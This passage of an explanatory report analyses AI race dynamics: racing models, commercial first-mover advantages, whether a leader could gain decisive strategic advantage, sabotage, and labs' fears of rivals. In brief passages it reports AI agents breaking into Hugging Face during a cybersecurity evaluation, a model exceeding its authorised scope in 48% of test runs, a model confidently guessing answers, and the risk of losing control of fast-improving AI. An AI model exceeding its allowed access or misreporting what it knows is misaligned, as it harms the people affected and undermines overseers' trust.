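In the early patent-race models, followers gave up when they could not get ahead. A follower with a dangerous technology can instead use it before it is ready. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, which gives both states a reason to wait.

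The laggard gambles by deploying early if enmity is high and its current technology could plausibly win. It waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too poor to win. Catching up makes a laggard that would have gambled more careful, because it can now achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap, the reverse of the 2013 model's result with public information. The leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, which is much the same motive as Tan's saviour premium.

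Partial improvements in safety can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other, and the most powerful version either can build carries some risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If that risk is above about 20%, both states hold off while the gap lasts, and if they draw level they use a safer version. If it is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, even though each such deployment would be safer. When enmity is so high that states would deploy their riskiest systems anyway, the same research reduces the danger.

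Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with more than two states, and when no level of knowledge is completely safe. Taken literally, their results imply that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against applying the results this broadly, because changing the gap may not be the best option even for those countries. Reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

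## Commercial rewards for arriving first

The prize for arriving first is an assumption in the racing models. For companies, much of that prize is money, and by late 2026 the AI market had existed long enough to give some idea of how long an early lead lasts. Sales figures are weak evidence about the military or political dominance that governments hope for or fear.

### How a company could keep its lead

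In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Lieberman and Montgomery identified much the same sources of advantage as Askell and colleagues: technology, scarce assets and switching costs. In AI, an early lead could last for several reasons:

- User data: people correct a model's mistakes and show which tasks they want done, and the developer can train its next model on that.
- Switching costs: a business that has built its software and tests around one model has to redo some of that work to move to another.
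- Talent: researchers want to work with the best models and the most chips.
- Capital and computing power: income from one model pays for the chips that train the next, and long contracts leave fewer chips for rivals.
- Brand: newcomers try the chatbot they have heard of.
- Faster research: a lab can use its best model on its own research before any rival has one as good.

Faster research could make a lead more valuable over time. If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every three months, the leader has twice the follower's capability, even though the lag is still three months.

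Lieberman and Montgomery also explained why followers can win. A follower can learn from the pioneer, and can enter when the technology changes while the pioneer is still committed to its old product. Golder and Tellis, in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47% of the pioneers had failed and that the pioneers' average market share was 10%. The early market leaders did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

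AI fits this pattern fairly well so far. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Earlier chatbots existed, but ChatGPT was the first to reach a mass market.

### First place changes hands

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines its results in an Intelligence Index. At the start of September 2026, it ranked Google seventh among AI developers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google was back in the top three by the end of the month (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and took first place on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It had lost the lead by 17 November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

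The table shows the top of the index through 2026. It draws on the firm's announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, and two articles from the technology site The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

| 2026 | First place | Closest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.5, 1 point behind |
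| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 points behind |
| April | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tied | |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra, level by 9 September |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 1 to 2 points behind |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Most of these margins are small, and the ranking depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on an index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three behind on software engineering. Google had released Carbon only to selected users when the model took first place. A company can therefore gain prestige from a top ranking before wide deployment brings in sales.

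### Users move more slowly than rankings

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, up from over 800 million in October 2025. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported from Alphabet's results. ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than these totals suggest, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts. Each app grew by about half in a year, so Google gained users quickly without clearly closing the gap. ChatGPT also stayed ahead through months when other companies had the top-ranked model, presumably because of habit and brand.

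Businesses that buy access to models behave somewhat differently. *State of AI* (2026) examines the use of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, across 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Most users of a new model soon left it, but some early groups stayed longer. About 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. For GPT-4o mini, only the group that joined at its July 2024 launch lasted.

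The study's explanation is that the first model able to do a valuable task attracts users who then build their software around it, and that the chance to win such users ends once rivals catch up. If so, releasing a model a few weeks earlier could win customers who stay long after it loses the lead. But people who try a model in its first month may be keener users, so the figures do not prove that being first made them loyal.

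*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives apps access to many models, and found that new models gain their users within weeks and that apps commonly use several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that most firms concentrate on a single model. Those using several seemed to be experimenting. Since OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, its data probably overstate how freely the wider market switches.

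### The premium for the newest model

Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times its predecessor in September 2026. Astra's successor in November cost 20% less per token, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Google launched both Argon and Carbon at half price. The premium for a given level of capability thus shrank within about ten weeks, partly because OpenAI's own newer models were cheaper.

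*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but finds no clear decline for flagship models. Buyers seem to spend their savings on better models. The typical intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of Demirer and colleagues' paper quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A developer that falls a year behind can therefore lose most of its pricing power even if its product has not become worse.

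It is less certain how much customers care about price. Across the models in *State of AI*, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate implies that use rises by slightly more than 10% when prices fall by 10%. The first figure probably understates the effect of a price cut alone, because it compares different models and cheap models are often weaker.

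Open-weight models limit how long a lead can last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight release as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

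Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These figures exclude unreleased models.

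Even a few months' lead seems to be worth a lot. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage from Demirer and colleagues in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Closed models must owe part of their share to qualities the tests do not measure, such as reliability, support and trust.

### Pressure from a temporary prize

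A lead of only three months can still give a company a reason to take risks. If a rival will release its next model on a date the leader cannot change, an extra month of testing uses up a third of the leader's time in front, even if it still releases first. The same month would matter much less to a company expecting a ten-year lead, unless the delay let a rival release first. But a company that loses one round can win the next, so no single release should justify a large danger.

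Investors make it harder for AI companies to wait. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion to expand AI over five years. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic need steadily better models to justify their valuations and to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors who pay that much are counting on large future profits. If they lose confidence, shares held by staff also lose value, which could make it harder to keep researchers.

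There is less evidence that investors react to the rankings themselves. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, which Huxiu attributes to weak advertising revenue and worsening cash flow. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment that quarter and had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. Being first did not reassure investors who were worried about the cost of competing. Alphabet is an imperfect test because it earns so much from advertising, and a company that sells little besides AI may be more exposed to changes in the rankings.

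### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also reward safety that customers notice, and developers already use it as a selling point. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises the system as its "most aligned model". One test measured whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI evidently expects customers to pay for an agent that stays within its instructions.

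Commercial pressure can also push a company to fix its models' faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Altman promised to prioritise making upcoming models "nice to work with". Defenders of competition expect this kind of response because users who notice a fault complain and can go elsewhere.

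Pressure from customers does not correct every fault they could notice. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked above Carbon in the Intelligence Index. Buyers may accept more guessing for more ability, or may not notice a confident wrong answer until much later.

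The market is best at discouraging harms that are frequent, visible and borne by the buyer, such as broken code or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It is poor at discouraging harms to other people. A company that uses a model to write software gains nothing directly when the same model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and it may be annoyed if the safeguard also blocks some of its own harmless requests. In that case, competition rewards weaker safeguards. Customers also cannot punish a laboratory for internal failures they never hear about.

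Publicity can bring hidden dangers to customers' attention. OpenAI based its new test partly on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer had bought those agents, but the company later used improved results on the test to sell its next model. Such correction comes only after an accident, so it cannot reliably prevent one that nobody would recover from.

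### A few winners with short leads

Du measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The AI market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five. This is far from winner-take-all, but still a small group. Looking back on 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models.

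Some parts of the market are much more concentrated. *State of AI* reports that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period studied, though its share dipped below 60% in November 2025. Leading in one kind of work can therefore be valuable even if no company leads in every kind.

So far, the commercial rewards seem to go to a few winners, whose individual models lose their advantage within weeks or months. The pressure to hurry remains even though second place is clearly worth something. In the earlier example of two labs and a month of testing, first place was worth 100 and second place 20. With the same 5% risk from each untested system, second place would have to be worth more than 90 for both labs to prefer testing.

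## Whether the first developer would gain decisive strategic advantage

A lead of a few months can temporarily win an AI company customers. People who urge states to race think a similar lead could one day give its holder power over everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the term's definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination".

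The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it, but must be able to. Even a very large lead can fall short of that. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. When a lead is contestable, rivals can still catch up, join forces or make attacking them too damaging for the leader.

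In some models of preemption, second place is worth nothing. This is plausible only if the winner can dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a finish line, and the only clear candidate they see is a decisive advantage. Without that advantage, the losers can resist the winner together and may catch up in time.

### From faster research to domination

The argument that the first developer would gain a decisive advantage has four steps:

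1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. The leading developer speeds up first, and its lead grows.
3. It turns the lead into economic output, cyberattacks or weapons that its rivals can't match.
4. Its rivals fail to copy, sabotage or deter it in time.

The conclusion requires all four steps to hold. If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones had, the chance of a decisive advantage would be 24%. People often state the argument with much more certainty than that, but a government would still take a 24% chance very seriously.

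### What a six-month lead is worth

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

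If a rival follows the same path L months behind, and horizons double every T months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/T) times as long as the rival's. A six-month lead gives a ratio of 3.2, so if the leader's model has a 27-hour horizon, the rival's has a horizon of about 8.5 hours. The table shows how the ratio changes if progress becomes two or three times as fast.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every 1.2 months |
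|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 12 months | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |

The ratio for a six-month lead is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A change that small would keep the ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6.

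It is much less clear what a ratio of three means. A model that can complete tasks three times as long is not three times as good at designing missiles. Equal ratios don't even represent equal gains on METR's own tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

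Real work is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If AI is as hard to apply in military and intelligence work as it is in engineering, a threefold lead on the benchmark may give only a modest advantage in those fields.

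Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the same doubt in terms of capability levels. Domination might require AI at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15, and a developer would need a very long lead, or very fast progress, to get that far ahead. People who favour racing seem to imagine instead that some level of AI will dominate anything weaker, including the level just below it.

### Whether AI research accelerates

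The best evidence for the first step comes from one company. METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this. It did so to avoid helping other developers speed up, which suggests it thinks rivals could copy what it is doing.

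In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If the extra progress came from algorithms alone, they must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
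2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, and experiments have not sped up, then doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

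By the same arithmetic, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, which shows how strong the obstacles are. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the seventh takes about three months, and a six-month lead grows from half a doubling to two. If each takes 10% more time, the seventh takes 21 months, and the same lead shrinks to less than a third of a doubling.

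Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic figures rule out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra research labour from helping at all. But the shortage could start to limit progress later, and some algorithms may work only at a larger scale than developers have reached, so he thinks continued acceleration "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, the range covered by the last two columns of the table.

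The AI Futures Project is more confident. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. A rival six months behind would then be halfway through that transition when the leader finished, compared with nine-tenths of the way through if it took five years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Much of the change in their forecast came from one heavily redacted study of one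 company, so another study could move it back.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee a longer lead, because rivals that automate their own research six months later stay six months behind.

### Theft and imitation

A rival can also catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, where a company at level 5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They put AI companies at levels 2 to 3 in 2025 and thought that no quick fix would bring them to level 4. A rival can also catch up without a break-in by training its own model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

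Theft limits how far ahead a developer can get. A rival that stole the newest model every six months, and could use it immediately, would never be more than six months behind. On present trends, the leader's time horizon would never be more than 3.2 times as long as the rival's. But the rival would need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it. If progress became three times as fast, the leader's time horizon could grow to 32 times the rival's between thefts.

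The leader's secrets may also become harder to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could help developers secure their systems, and that nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more. A company with better AI could find its own security flaws before its rivals do. It could also replace many of the employees who might otherwise leak its secrets.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

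A leader might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Davidson explores how the leading AI country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. The argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger, since a leader that grew at the same rate as other countries would keep the same share of world output. Growth could speed up in this way if AI and robots did most of the work and a bigger economy could build more of both.

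Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and initially grow at 6% and 4% a year, with each growth rate rising in proportion to the economy's size. They reach 150 and 67 after 10 years, and 600 and 100 after 15. The larger economy's share of total output has then risen from 60% to 86%. The smaller one has fallen far behind even though its own growth has sped up every year.

Trade among other countries could prevent the first developer from gaining a decisive advantage. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and Davidson points out that the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore first have to produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States quite plausibly could, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to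 about 70%. (A share of 25% cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison presumably uses the ratio of American to foreign output, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total.) Alternatively, the United States could form a bloc with its allies, since together they already produce more than half. China could also pass half if it took the lead in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous amount of industrial construction.

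The British case supports the claim that a technological lead can greatly raise a country's share of output, but it also suggests that the gain won't last, because other countries copied the factories and railways, and Germany and the United States caught up. Davidson's leader has to reach the period of very fast growth before others catch up with it. A commenter on the essay thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very tight blockade. Other countries would have strong reasons to do both if they expected it to outgrow them.

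### Factories and armies

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a better weapon design needs factories, budgets and training before it can change a war. Carrying out even a brilliant plan for drone swarms requires thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests, and intelligence alone does not resolve those conflicts. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effects may come from making a country's defence industry more efficient, which probably depends more on the country's society and government than on its AI.

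AI might shorten these delays too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which suggests that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of ordinary progress. Weapons five years more advanced than the enemy's would give an army a real advantage, but hardly enough to conquer a major power. A two-year lead would be worth twenty years of progress, which could be enough.

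Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the quickest way to turn an AI lead into power. Fearon accepts that a state able to fix all its own security flaws while disabling an enemy's communications could gain a large battlefield advantage, at least for a while, but he is unsure whether this is realistic. If both sides have such tools, he expects attackers to become more cautious, because neither side can trust its systems to work.

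### Surviving nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to military domination. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could destroy cities in return. A leader in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence to escape that threat.

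An attacker launching a nuclear first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. If it had to hit 100 targets and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would still miss at least one about one time in ten, and each surviving target could be used to destroy one of its cities. It also couldn't rehearse the attack, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds.

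The defender can make an attack harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or moving submarines into lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because the defender could smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon thinks only something like mass mind control would make an AI-enabled attacker safe, and notes that nuclear weapons would not be the main worry in that case.

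Fearon's argument is persuasive for countries with well-hidden weapons and time to adapt. It's weaker for a country whose forces are vulnerable today and that can't build submarines as fast as its rival improves. He accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a leader might dominate much of the world and still be unable to invade China, Russia or the United States. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but it would still be bad for the countries being dominated.

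Nuclear weapons also protect territory better than they protect economic position. A state whose economy was outgrowing the rest of the world's could leave a nuclear rival's borders alone and become a hundred times richer. By then it might have defences that the rival could not overcome, although Fearon would expect the rival to have found new ways to threaten it.

### Sabotage before the leader arrives

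A rival that fears domination can try to slow the leader instead of trying to catch up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals would disable any project that seemed close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the three envisage covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power expected this response, none would have much to gain by racing to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the other two parts of their strategy, which are to stop AI capabilities and advanced chips from spreading and to make sure that rivals don't reach superintelligence first.

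Sabotage could reduce a leader's advantage without stopping its project. If it cut a six-month lead to four months, the ratio of the leader's time horizon to its rival's would fall from 3.2 to 2.2. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could hold AI back permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If projects became secure against hacking before then, rivals could sabotage them only with missile strikes, and a mistake about what a data centre contained could start a nuclear war. The threat of sabotage also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it.

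*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a defensive alternative in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and learns to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whoever develops AGI first. These preparations would make the fourth step of the argument less likely to hold and make coming second more bearable, although they could fail against a sufficiently large lead.

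### Finishing first without control

An AI system gives its developer a decisive advantage only if the developer can control it. Rapid self-improvement would extend a developer's lead the most, but it would also make losing control more likely because there would be less time to check each version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this argument against the view that an intelligence explosion would give the leader a decisive advantage.

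Suppose hurrying raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 40% to 70%, but lowers its chance of controlling what it builds from 80% to 60%. Finishing first is worth racing for only if the developer controls the system, and the chance of doing both rises only from 32% to 42%. The chance of finishing first with a system it can't control rises from 8% to 28%. Hurrying also halves the chance that a rival wins, from 60% to 30%, so a developer that fears the rival enough may still choose to hurry.

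Even if AI did what its owners wanted, the seizure of power and the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman warn of could still happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back.

They summarise their case with payoffs for two countries that each decide whether to race. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to matter.

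| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people who favour racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage too | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the bottom row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country with those payoffs still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless.

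The bottom row may also understate their case. If being first is less likely to bring domination, being left behind should be less harmful, yet the payoff for holding back alone is still 0. If that payoff were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races. Whether it should be that high depends on the obstacles already described, especially nuclear forces that would survive an attack.

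### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines how a lead changes over time rather than any single level of capability. In some of its simulations, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. A leader can create this feedback by learning from the data its customers generate or by spending its profits on infrastructure that its rival can't afford, so it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

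A lead therefore looks decisive when the gap keeps widening and the follower becomes less and less able to compete. A widening gap in capability is not enough, because a constant six-month delay produces one whenever progress speeds up. Stronger evidence would be a rival that used to need six months to match the leader needing nine and then fifteen, despite spending more and copying what it could. Public models show little sign of this, since first place changed hands several times in 2026, but the pattern could be different among unreleased models. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace would help answer the question only alongside the same measurement at OpenAI and Google.

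Evidence about military power would be harder to get, because a state that could track every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep that secret. RAND also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that is already far ahead. A government that acted on this finding would respond to a lead long before anyone could show that it was decisive.

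## Beliefs about falling behind and the language of a race

Nobody knows whether a lead will be decisive, so developers and governments act on what they expect. Their choices depend on how large they think the prize is, how close they think their rivals are, and how bad they think a rival's victory would be.

### Release now or keep testing

Suppose a lab has a system that is 80% likely to be safe. Further testing would raise that to 90%, but with probability r a rival will first release its own system, also 80% likely to be safe, and end the race. As in the 2013 model, the lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the lab's enmity toward the rival.

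Releasing now is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth

0.9(1 − r) + 0.8(1 − e)r,

so waiting is better only if

r < 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8e).

The formula compares the losses from two possible mistakes. If the lab hurries and no rival was about to release, it loses the 0.1 that testing would have added. If the lab waits and a rival releases, it gets 0.8(1 − e) instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.8e.

| Enmity (e) | Cost of hurrying needlessly | Cost of waiting and being overtaken | Waiting is better if r is below |
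|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

A lab that expects a rival to overtake it gains little from testing its system, because testing helps only if the lab gets to release that system. If the chance of being overtaken is 10%, extra testing lowers the risk of a disaster by 9 percentage points, from 20% to 11%. If the chance is 90%, extra testing lowers the risk by only one point, because the rival's system will probably be released instead.

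A lab can also hurry without caring who wins. If its enmity is 0 but it thinks the rival's system is 60% safe, waiting is better only if r is below 33%. This incentive is a milder form of Tan's saviour premium, and it applies to a lab with entirely public-spirited motives.

Suppose the lab's enmity is 0.5 and it believes r is 30% when the true value is 10%. The lab reasons correctly from this wrong estimate and releases at once, which makes the chance of a disaster 20% instead of 11%.

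### Google as the rival to beat

Laboratory experiments can test how people behave when they know they are behind, but the founders of AI companies had to guess whether they were. Some of their guesses are recorded in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

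Altman did not conclude that the new lab should cut corners on safety. In June he told Musk that it should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Rivalry affected OpenAI's spending at once. On 11 December 2015, the day the lab launched, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

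On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Three days later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Greg Brockman to offer researchers more money.

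Musk's advice about overestimating competitors makes sense for someone with high enmity. He thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and at an enmity of 1 the loss from being overtaken is eight times the loss from hurrying needlessly. For people who don't mind which company succeeds, the advice is wrong in this example, because every needless rush hurts them but they lose nothing if a lab waits and a rival with an equally safe system finishes first.

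The emails show that fear of a rival influenced pay, recruitment and the decision to found a company. They don't show anyone skipping a safety test, and in 2016 OpenAI had no powerful system to test. The emails are a selection released by the parties to a lawsuit, but the founders wrote them years before the dispute.

The same fear later influenced how OpenAI raised money. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and they and Musk agreed that this required a for-profit company. By its account, Musk left in February 2018, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. OpenAI published this to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. In both sides' versions, the fear that one lab would dominate led people to start more labs, and in most of the models, more labs make the race more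 dangerous.

### Joining the race to make it safer

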